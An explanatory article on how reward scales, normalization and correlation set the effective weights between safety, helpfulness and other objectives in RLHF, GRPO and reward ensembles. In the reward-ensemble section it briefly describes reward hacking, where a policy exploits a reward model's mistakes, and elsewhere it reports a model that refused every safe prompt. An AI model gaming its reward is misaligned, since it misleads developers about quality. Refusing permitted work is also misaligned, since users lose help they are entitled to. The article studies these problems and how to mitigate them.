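# How Normalization and Scaling Choices Set Hidden Weights Between Alignment Objectives

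## What a weight means when objectives are added together

Developers usually train a language model toward several aims at once, such as helping the user, avoiding harm, being accurate and perhaps being brief. The common method expresses each aim as a number, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds the results. Each aim in the sum is an *objective*. Priorities depend on both the weights and the scale of the numbers they multiply, although developers often treat the weights alone as a statement of priorities. The scale usually depends on other choices, such as how someone trained a scoring model, how the code normalizes the numbers, and whether it sums or averages a loss.

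### Two scores with equal weights

Suppose one score measures the safety of an answer and another its helpfulness. Across the answers that a model gives, the safety score has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the helpfulness score one of 3. The developer cares about both equally and writes

R = 0.5 × safety + 0.5 × helpfulness.

If the two scores are uncorrelated, their variances add:

Var(R) = 0.5² × 0.2² + 0.5² × 3² = 0.01 + 2.25 = 2.26.

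Safety contributes 0.01 of the total variance of 2.26, or about 0.4%. Variance matters because training compares answers with one another, so anything all the answers share cancels out. Here nearly all the difference between a high total and a low one comes from helpfulness. For safety to contribute as much, the developer would have to multiply its weight by 15, from 0.5 to 7.5, since 3 / 0.2 = 15.

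The number that the designer writes in front of an objective is its *stated weight*, wᵢ. Its *effective weight* is the share of the combined signal that it supplies:

effective weight of objective i = Cov(wᵢrᵢ, R) / Var(R),

where rᵢ is the score for objective i and R the weighted total. The shares always sum to one. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace this definition to Stanley and Wang, who introduced it around 1970 in psychometrics, where the practical question was how to combine the parts of a test into one mark.

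School ratings in Colorado show how much stated and effective weights can differ in practice. The state rates its high schools on average achievement, students' growth, and readiness for college and work, with stated weights of 30%, 40% and 30%. Growth gets the most weight because officials consider it the better measure of what a school contributes. Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, computed the effective weights for 420 schools and found 38.8%, 28.7% and 32.5%. Growth therefore had the smallest effective weight, because schools differ much less in growth than in achievement, whose variance is nearly three times as large. When Shear and Nath gave all three indicators the same variance before adding them, the effective weight of growth was 40.7%.

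### What correlation does

Written out, the numerator of the effective weight has two parts:

Cov(wᵢrᵢ, R) = wᵢ²σᵢ² + Σⱼ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, summed over the other objectives j,

where σ is a standard deviation and ρ a correlation. The first part belongs to the objective alone. The second is variation that it shares with the others, and it can be much the larger of the two. If safety and helpfulness have a correlation of +0.5, safety's effective weight rises from 0.4% to 3.5%, though neither its stated weight nor its spread has changed. At a correlation of −0.5 it is −3.1%. The sign turns at a correlation of about −0.07, which is to say almost at once.

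As an idealization, suppose a training step multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(ηR), with η small, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The average safety score changes at a rate of exactly Cov(safety, R). If that covariance is negative, safety has a negative effective weight, and the step makes the model less safe even though the safety score has a positive coefficient. This is plausible because helpfulness and safety conflict on some prompts.

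Negative values are also the main objection to the definition. Paruolo and colleagues object that a negative number cannot be a portion of a variance, and they prefer to measure the expected fall in the variance of the total if a given component were held fixed. Their example is a dean who gives equal weight to research, teaching and administration, all standardized to the same variance, when teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and research is unrelated to either. Their measure, which here is the squared correlation with the total, is 0.23 for research and 0.66 for each of the others. On the covariance definition, the shares are 23%, 39% and 39%. Both measures rank research last, but the gap is wider on theirs. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) proves that a component's own contribution to the variance of a total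 has an unambiguous definition only when the components are uncorrelated, so no refinement will settle which measure is right.

In language-model training, rewards are often correlated, sometimes by design. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools. Its rewards for format, length and structure fell to zero whenever the accuracy reward was not positive, so the rewards rose and fell together. Even after the rewards were normalized to equal variance, the covariance between them made up an estimated 34% of the variance of the weighted sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four.

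### From scores to a training signal

Most of the methods at issue belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or grew out of it. A *reward model* is a network trained on human or AI judgments to score answers. During training the language model, called the *policy* in this setting, answers a prompt; one sampled answer is a *rollout*, and the reward model gives it a score r. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, states the standard objective as

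maximize E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes the distance between the policy π and the *reference model* π_ref, a fixed earlier version of the same model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the *KL coefficient* β sets how strongly that distance is penalized. Training therefore adds two objectives together even when there is only one reward.

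To raise the average reward, the algorithm changes the model's parameters along the policy gradient:

∇J = E[A · ∇ log π(y | x)].

For each prompt x and rollout y, the factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The *advantage* A, which measures how much better the rollout scored than some baseline, sets the size and sign of the step in that direction. All the objectives affect the update only through A, apart from a KL penalty that some implementations keep as a separate term in the loss.

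Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, samples a *group* of rollouts for the same prompt and takes the group as its own yardstick:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The simplest way to handle several objectives is to replace the reward with the weighted total R. The table does this for the two scores from the start of this section. The answers cover every combination of safe or unsafe and helpful or unhelpful, and the two scores have standard deviations of exactly 0.2 and 3 across the four answers.

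| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Advantage, safety weight 0.5 | Advantage, safety weight 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 0.9 | 10 | +1.06 | +1.41 |
| Unsafe but helpful | 0.5 | 10 | +0.93 | 0 |
| Safe but unhelpful | 0.9 | 4 | −0.93 | 0 |
| Unsafe and unhelpful | 0.5 | 4 | −1.06 | −1.41 |

With equal stated weights, training reinforces the unsafe but helpful answer almost as strongly as the safe and helpful one, and suppresses the safe but unhelpful answer. With 15 times as much weight on safety as on helpfulness, training treats the two mixed answers equally, which is presumably what a developer who set both weights to 0.5 intended.

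Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't correct the imbalance, because it scales both contributions equally. That standard deviation depends mainly on the reward that varies most. In a three-reward example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), the variance of one reward accounts for 91% of the variance of the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the general relation between a reward's spread and its correlation with the advantage.

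### What cancels and what does not

Adding 100 to every safety score has no effect, because the baseline rises by the same amount and the subtraction removes it. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline depends only on the prompt and not on the answer. This is because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward contributes zero to the gradient on average. The constant must be the same for all answers to a prompt. A flat penalty for answers that exceed a length limit applies to only some rollouts, so it amounts to another objective.

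Multiplying the whole loss by a constant is nearly harmless too, for a reason that lies in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. With plain gradient descent, ten times the loss means steps ten times as long. Language-model training mostly uses Adam or its variant AdamW. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) writes out the rule: Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves each parameter by

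step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiply every gradient by ten and both m and √v grow tenfold, so the factor drops out. *Unit Scaling* (2023), which credits the observation to Adam's inventors, Kingma and Ba, gives the conditions under which the cancellation is exact: ε must be zero, and the factor must stay constant throughout training. Clipping gradients at a fixed length, a common safeguard, also weakens the cancellation, since a larger loss runs into the limit more often.

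With Adam, scaling one term of the loss can change the update even when scaling the whole loss does not. Suppose that, for a single parameter, the safety term has a gradient of +2 and the helpfulness term has a gradient of −1, so the sum is +1. When the gradient is steady, Adam's step depends only on the gradient's sign, so multiplying both terms by ten doesn't change the step. Multiplying only the helpfulness term by ten makes the sum 2 − 10 = −8, which reverses the step's direction without changing its length.

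Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, found one exception in vision networks where several tasks share a trunk and each has its own output branch. Adam cancels a constant factor on a task's loss in that task's branch, but not in the shared trunk. In a language model trained toward several objectives, the objectives share nearly all the parameters, so the exception covers little of it. Giving each objective its own copy of the optimizer would extend the exception to the whole network. A stated weight in front of an objective's loss would then do nothing, because, as *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* notes, scaling the objective's gradients has no effect in that setup.

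The cleanest experiments on this point come from forecasting. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from many data series at once, some with values in the single digits and some in the thousands. Many such models rescale each input series, then undo the rescaling before computing the error. With a squared error, a series on ten times the scale then gets a hundred times the gradient for the same relative mistake. In a controlled test with plain gradient descent on three artificial sources, with scales of roughly 1 : 3 : 10, the model learned the largest source 50 times faster than the smallest. The disparity remained when the overall size of the gradient was matched to that of a run without the problem. The choice of scale also mattered with an adaptive optimizer. In larger runs with AdamW, computing the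 error on rescaled values lowered the forecast error in all 24 comparisons of model and benchmark, by about a fifth on average. The optimizer receives a batch's gradient after the terms have been added together, so it cannot separate them. This follows from arithmetic and also applies to language models, though the size of the effect may differ.

### An older lesson from decision analysis

Decision analysts met this problem long before today's language models. In multiattribute value theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976, an analyst scores each option on several attributes, usually from 0 for the worst available outcome to 1 for the best, then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Each weight reflects the value of going all the way from the worst outcome to the best on that attribute.

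Someone choosing a flat by rent and commute might say that rent matters twice as much. If the rents on the list span $100 a month and the commutes span 50 minutes, and each is divided by its span, weights of 2 to 1 make a minute of travel worth $1 of monthly rent. If the list gains some expensive flats, so that the rents span $1,000, the same weights make a minute worth $10, even though the person's feelings about commuting have not changed. Keeping the minute at $1 would require weights of 20 to 1.

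People seldom make that correction on their own. In the two experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, subjects who judged importance directly gave weights that did not change with the range at all. A developer who sets the weight on a safety reward to 0.5 is making this kind of judgment. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that subjects did adjust their weights, but by less than the theory requires.

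In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective needed to make up for a given loss on another. Stated weights determine this trade-off because their ratio is an exchange rate between units, as Paruolo and colleagues also observe of rankings. With equal weights, one point of safety offsets one point of helpfulness. If a developer intends exactly that, the weights need no correction. Safety's small effective weight then correctly reflects how little the answers differ in safety.

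So a gap between stated and effective weight is not in itself an error. Olaleye and colleagues likewise concede that correlated rewards need no adjustment if the weights are meant for the raw rewards, and that only a developer who wants each weight to apply to what is distinctive about its reward has a reason to intervene. However, reading weights as exchange rates requires meaningful units. Dollars and minutes are meaningful, but it is much less clear what one point on a reward model's scale is worth.

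Unlike in the flat-hunter's case, the spread of the scores changes as the model learns. Once most answers are about equally safe, the safety score's standard deviation might fall from 0.2 to 0.1. Its effective weight in the example would then drop from 0.4% to 0.1%, even though the stated weight had not changed.

Scale enters the training and steering of language models at five main points:

- The reward. Each reward model has a spread of its own, and a rule that awards 0 or 1 has another.
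- Group normalization. An algorithm can add the rewards and then normalize the total, or normalize each reward and then add. The two orders produce different effective weights.
- The averaging of the loss. An average over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a batch lets long answers count for more than short ones. An average within each answer first makes every answer count the same.
- The KL term. Multiplying the reward by ten shifts the balance with the penalty exactly as dividing β by ten would.
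- The steering vector, a direction that developers add to a model's internal activations while it runs, to shift its behavior without further training. The size of the shift is the coefficient times the vector's length, so equal coefficients on vectors of unequal length are unequal weights.

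## How a learned reward gets its scale

A developer who adds two reward models together rarely chose the spread of either one, because the spread comes out of training. Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a labeler reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such picks into scores is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

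P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Lambert starts from the assumption that every answer has a positive strength, e^r, where r is its score, and wins comparisons in proportion to that strength. The difference between two answers' scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that labelers pick the first over the second. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means that labelers pick the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. Training adjusts the network to minimize −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the comparisons.

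### What comparisons fix and what they leave open

Only differences between answers to the same prompt enter this loss. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 40 from every score for another leaves the loss unchanged. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the data cannot determine this added constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. The constant is usually harmless because the baseline removes it during policy training, but it matters when a developer compares the raw score with a fixed threshold or applies a nonlinear function to it.

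The size of the differences is not free in the same way. Suppose a fraction p of labelers pick answer A over answer B. For a score gap d, the average loss on that pair is

−p · log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) · log sigmoid(−d).

Its slope in d is sigmoid(d) − p, which is zero when d = log(p / (1 − p)). So the best-fitting gap depends only on how often the labelers agree:

| Labelers who pick A | Fitted gap |
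|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

Suppose labelers agree 90% of the time about which of two answers is more helpful, and 60% of the time about which is safer. If a developer adds the two raw scores with equal stated weights, safety contributes a gap of 0.41, a little under a fifth of the 2.20 gap from helpfulness. If the two scores vary in that proportion and are uncorrelated, safety's effective weight is about 3%.

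Disagreement between labelers shrinks the fitted gap, whatever its cause. If careful labelers would agree 90% of the time, but a careless process flips one recorded label in five, the recorded agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The fitted gap then falls from 2.20 to 1.05, which roughly halves the objective's weight. Accuracy tests may not reveal the problem, since random flips shrink the gaps without reversing them. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced a quarter of their training labels at random, and their reward models still matched the benchmark accuracy of models trained on clean labels.

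Developers often have a single label per pair, so the recorded p is 0 or 1, as *ResponseRank* (2025) observes. Others merge several labels into one before training, as with the reward models in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). The network can then learn a 60–40 split only by pooling similar pairs. If those pairs carry opposite labels, no large gap fits them all. How much the network pools depends on its design and on how long it trains.

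### Training length, model size and hand-picked numbers

Once the network orders a pair correctly, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss further. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss as 0.313 for a gap of 1 and 0.049 for a gap of 3. If the network orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the total loss, and doubling them again lowers it more, so no finite scale is optimal. Afsharrad and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for losses that use graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and they add a penalty to keep the scale finite.

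Extra passes over the data can therefore stretch the scores without changing any ranking, and regularization counteracts this. Model size probably matters for the same reason. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open-weight chat models, found that larger reward models were more accurate on the same data. A network that orders more of its training pairs correctly has more score gaps it can widen to reduce its loss, though accuracy doesn't itself measure how spread out the scores are.

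The resulting scales can be very different. Afsharrad and colleagues trained one reward model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and another with their own loss, using the same base model and data. On a common benchmark, when the plain model ranked a pair of responses wrongly, the gap between their rewards averaged 3.8. Some gaps were as large as 20, which corresponds to odds of almost 500 million to one, far more confidence than any set of human labels supports. The other model's wrong gaps averaged 0.5 and never exceeded 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret the smaller gaps as better calibration, but part of the difference may come from a smaller reward scale, since their penalty holds the scale down and they compare the gaps in raw units.

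Developers who use graded labels also choose numbers that affect the scale. The Llama 2 team tried subtracting a margin of 3 from the gap for "significantly better" pairs, 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 still gives a loss of 0.69, the same as a 50/50 prediction, so the network has to learn larger gaps for pairs with a clear preference. Another method assigns each grade a probability, for example 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. By the formula above, these probabilities set target gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

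Some reward models predict ratings directly, so their scores take the range of the rating scale. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network with two outputs, a Bradley-Terry score and a set of attribute ratings. One variant averages the two, although the first is in log-odds and the second in rating points. It did about as well as the Bradley-Terry score alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the features that the two outputs share, but the result would be the same if the Bradley-Terry score varied far more than the ratings and so largely determined the average.

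With rule-based scores, someone chooses the range directly. A rule scored 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 if half the answers pass and 0.22 if 95% do. Scoring it 0 or 10 makes the standard deviation ten times larger. The wording of the grading question also affects the spread. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), a language model asked to grade answers between 0 and 1 returned almost only 0, 0.5 and 1. The paper switched to a yes-or-no question and used the probability of "yes" as the score, which allows intermediate values and so generally gives the same rule a different spread.

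### Low variance and slow training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied what the spread does when there is only one reward. They separate two properties of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Reward variance is the variance of its scores over the answers that the policy actually gives to a prompt. Their main theorem says that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

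(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

A reward with a tenth of the spread has a hundredth of the variance, which multiplies this lower bound by about 4.6. The bound holds however accurate the reward model is. Researchers already knew that low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues show that it also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly during training. A second theorem, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

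The experiments used a strong existing reward model as the ground truth and trained five others on its judgments. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Another reward model kept the ground truth's rankings but squeezed its scores closer together. All the reward models were then normalized to one scale. Reward variance on the policy's answers was 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained models, 0.256 for the ground truth and 0.111 for the squeezed version.

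After one pass of training, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in whatever reward the run was using and at 0.83 with the gain in the ground truth. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28 with the gain in the ground truth. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one built to demonstrate the effect. The squeezed reward, though perfectly accurate, did clearly worse than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the trained reward models raised the ground truth faster than training on the ground truth itself. Accuracy also mattered later in training, when the ground truth leveled off sooner under an imperfect reward and could decline. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the ground truth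 did not improve correspondingly.

Each run had one reward, so the experiments do not test a sum of rewards. The theorem also assumes plain gradient steps. With Adam, compressing a single reward would matter much less, because Adam cancels a constant factor on the whole gradient. It does not cancel a factor on just one reward in a sum, so a reward with low variance improves slowly and also has little influence on the direction of each step.

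### Ways of putting two rewards on one scale

The simplest remedy is to standardize each reward model's output by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores on a fixed reference set of answers. This assumes that rewards with equal weights should have equal spread, and that the reference answers resemble those the policy will give. The second assumption is fragile. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on one scale before training, yet the reward variance on the policy's answers differed twofold among the five trained models. Normalizing within GRPO groups uses the current rollouts instead of a fixed reference set.

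*Llama 2* used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, each with scores between 0 and 1, and gave each answer only one of the two scores. An answer received its safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit unsafe answers or if the safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise it received its helpfulness score. *Llama 2* then converted the result to log-odds and standardized it, partly for stability and partly to balance it against the KL penalty.

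Only one score counts for any answer, but training still compares answers scored by different models, so there is still an exchange rate between the two objectives. For example, an untagged prompt might have one answer with a safety score of 0.14 and a helpfulness score of 0.95, and another with 0.16 for safety and 0.10 for helpfulness. The first falls below the safety threshold, so it receives its safety score of 0.14. The second receives its helpfulness score of 0.10 and ranks lower, even though it passed the threshold. The rule therefore depends on a given score meaning the same thing in both models. For the threshold to work, the constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves free must also be similar across prompts. That may have held well enough here, since *Llama 2* reports that its scores tracked human ratings of single answers. On Meta's own safety test, the threshold caught 55% of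 unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

Wang and colleagues started from the goal that an answer should be good on every objective at once. They call an answer good on one objective if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and derive the transformed reward

u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the transformed reward u is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. Adding the transformed rewards therefore multiplies the probabilities, which gives the probability that the answer is good on all objectives if the judgments on a given answer are independent. In the paper's example, one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two objectives, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw scores of each answer add up to 4.39, so a plain sum ranks them equally. The transformed sum favors the balanced answer, whose probability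 of being good on both objectives is 0.81, about 1.8 times the other answer's 0.45.

The transformation makes an objective's weight depend on how well the answer already scores on it. The slope of u is 0.95 when the score is 3 below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.05 when it is 3 above. An objective that the policy has met therefore loses nearly all its influence. Wang and colleagues saw no clear meaning in adding stated weights to this transformation, so they used the reference scores instead. A higher reference keeps an objective active for longer.

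They tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness, with a small Google model as the policy, and compared it with the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. With the transformed sum, answers beat the starting model's median on both objectives more often, whether they used reinforcement learning or picked the best of up to 191 sampled answers. In a test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 hurt performance. The second result is expected, because the free constant makes 0 mark a different level of quality for each prompt.

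But the method doesn't correct for noisy labels. The transformation halves the gap between two answers equally far above and below the reference, whatever the gap's size. The gaps of 2.20 and 0.41 become 1.10 and 0.20, so safety still has about a fifth of the other objective's weight.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) fitted the weights instead of normalizing the scores. A language model estimates the probability that each of about twenty statements is true of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or judgmental language. The total reward is the ordinary reward model's raw score plus a weighted sum of these probabilities. The researchers generated answers whose correct order they knew from their safety policy, then chose weights so that the total for a better answer exceeded the total for a worse one by at least 1 wherever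 possible. The fit automatically accounts for the reward model's scale. If the reward model's scores were ten times as large, the rules would need much larger weights to overturn its mistakes. The weights are therefore valid only for that reward model, and the margin of 1 is in that model's units.

In human evaluations, 97.3% of answers from the resulting model contained no disallowed content, and it avoided needless refusals on 97.0% of safe prompts. Training on human safety labels gave 100% and 84.7%. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for one with disallowed content, and then multiplied the whole set by ten. This is a direct test of scale, because the rules and their proportions stayed the same:

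| Weights on the rules | Refusals in the ideal style | Answers without disallowed content | Safe prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2.9% | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| By hand, times ten | 67.5% | 98.6% | 87.7% |
| Fitted | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

(The paper's table appears to have the last two headings swapped; the order here follows its text.) Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten moved each of the last two columns by about 2.5 points, in opposite directions. Those shifts could be partly noise, since the standard errors are 0.5 to 1.6 points, but the change in refusal style is far too large for that. Before the increase, the rules evidently carried too little weight relative to the reward model's raw score for the model to learn that style.

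In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) extended fitted weights to 89 criteria drawn from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They fitted the weights to a language model's rankings, then deliberately changed some of the weights. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the trained models both more helpful and more harmful. Their method trains on the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, so only the proportions between the weights matter, and multiplying them all by ten would change nothing.

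Ranking rewards discards the size of the differences between them. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) sort the rollouts in a group by reward and assign evenly spaced advantages from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst. They argue that reward models are more reliable about order than about the size of the differences, because they learn from comparisons. With groups of eight and GPT-5 as the judge, GOPO won up to about 60% of comparisons with GRPO at the same training step, and it reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. By their formula, though, GOPO's mean squared advantage in a group of eight is 1.71 times GRPO's, and they report faster drift from the reference model. Some of the speed may come from these larger advantages, which reduce the KL penalty's relative weight.

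Choi and colleagues used one reward model per run. If a developer ranked the answers in each group separately on several rewards and then added the ranks, every objective would have the same spread in every group. Every difference in order would then get full weight, however small. For example, four answers with safety scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87 would get the same advantages as four with 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.

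### When a small spread is correct

A narrow spread may be accurate, but standardizing and ranking both correct for it anyway. If labelers split 60–40 because two answers are about equally safe, a gap of 0.41 is right, and stretching it to 2.20 would train the policy on a distinction that people barely see.

Within a single objective, the evidence suggests that small reward gaps tend to mark close calls. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) scored each pair of responses with ten reward models and averaged the gaps. The larger the average gap, the more often the recorded preference matched GPT-4's, and many gaps were close to zero. *Llama 2* likewise reports that its annotators agreed more on pairs that were clearly different.

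The argument is weaker when it compares one objective with another. Mu and colleagues' first model trained on human safety labels refused every safe prompt in their evaluation. Its reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The scores were close because only a third of the safe prompts in the data included a bad refusal for comparison, even though the labelers had clear instructions that such refusals were bad. After the researchers added more of these comparisons, the next model no longer refused everything.

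Even perfect labels measure how easily people can tell two answers apart, not how much the difference matters. If 99% of labelers can say which answer is shorter and 75% can say which piece of medical advice is more dangerous, the raw reward gaps are 4.60 and 1.10. Adding the raw rewards together would make brevity count about four times as much as danger, which few developers would want.

A developer can check which case applies by having several people label the same pairs and rate how large each difference is. If they disagree on which option is better but call the difference slight, the small reward gap is probably right. If they disagree and each calls the difference large, the small gap is hiding either error or a real conflict of values. If a correction is needed, multiplying the whole objective by one constant does less harm than ranking, because it keeps the gaps in close calls small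 relative to those in clear cases.

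## Reward ensembles: averages, minimums and penalties for disagreement

A language model trained against a single reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates long answers, for instance, the answers get longer and score higher, but people like them no better. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. A common defense is to train an *ensemble* of several reward models, called *members*, for the same objective and combine their scores, in the hope that the members will make different mistakes.

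Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the three usual rules for combining the scores r₁, …, r_k of k members:

- Mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k. Errors that differ between members partly cancel.
- Minimum: the lowest of the k scores. An answer gets a high reward only if every member scores it highly.
- Variance penalty: the mean minus λ times the variance of the k scores. An answer loses reward when the members disagree about it.

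All three rules use the members' raw scores, so the result depends on each member's units.

### Three members and two answers

Suppose members 1 and 2 each give answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, while member 3 gives A 1.5 and B 2. All three rules then rank A first. The table shows A's combined reward minus B's as the scale or offset of member 3's scores changes. Member 3 still ranks B above A in every case, and a negative entry means B wins.

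| Member 3's scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.58 |
| Multiplied by 10 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +20.33 |
| Lowered by 10 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −2.75 |

Multiplying member 3's scores by 10 widens its gap between the answers from 0.5 to 5, which outweighs the other two members' gaps of 1 in the mean. Subtracting 10 from its scores instead doesn't change which answer has the higher mean, but member 3's score is now always the lowest, so the minimum depends only on member 3.

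The variance penalty goes wrong in a less obvious way. If member i has an offset cᵢ, the variance between members becomes

Var(r + c) = Var(r) + Var(c) + 2 Cov(r, c).

The middle term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the baseline removes it. The last term depends on the answer. It changes member i's weight from 1/k to

(1/k) × [1 − 2λ(cᵢ − c̄)],

where c̄ is the average offset. In the last row of the table, members 1 and 2 end up with weights of −0.78 each and member 3 with 2.56. Training would then push down the scores of two of the three members. A member's weight turns negative once its offset is more than 1/(2λ) above the average, which is 1 point at λ = 0.5 and 5 points at λ = 0.1.

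The coefficient λ has units too. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, which has the same effect on the balance as doubling λ. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem, though not the one with offsets.

Offsets between real members can be large, since training on comparisons leaves a constant free for each prompt. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. They measured the variance between members of the score for the better answer in a pair, and then of the gap between the better and the worse answer, from which any offset drops out:

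| Prompts | Variance of the score | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If a member's errors on the two answers are independent and equally large, each answer accounts for half of the gap's variance. On that assumption, only about 28% of the disagreement on chat prompts and about 1% on reasoning prompts concerns the answer itself, and the rest is offset. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) ran a similar check on ten reward models and concluded that constant offsets could not explain all of the disagreement. They don't explain all of it here either, but a variance penalty computed on such scores would consist mostly of offset.

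### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment. Its preferences served as training labels for ensembles of five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They describe no step for putting the five models' scores on one scale. Identical data and settings probably gave the scores similar spreads, but nothing fixed their offsets.

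In one set of tests, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best, a method called *best-of-n*. By the large reward model's scores, ensembles improved on the average single member by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, quality eventually declined as n grew when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced reward hacking, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

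Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, noting that the free constant makes the median and the minimum "meaningless". They added a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. This constrains the offset of each model's scores but not their spread.

For each task and model size, they pretrained five networks from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data from the same source. But when one reward model chose the answers, models from other pretraining runs gave those answers clearly lower scores than models from the same run did. Ensembles of five were therefore more robust when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. In best-of-64 summarization with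 the largest reward models, answers chosen by an ensemble with different pretraining beat the starting model's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining scores mattered less. With different pretraining, the win rate was 90.0% for the mean, 89.5% for the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% for the median and 88.3% for the minimum.

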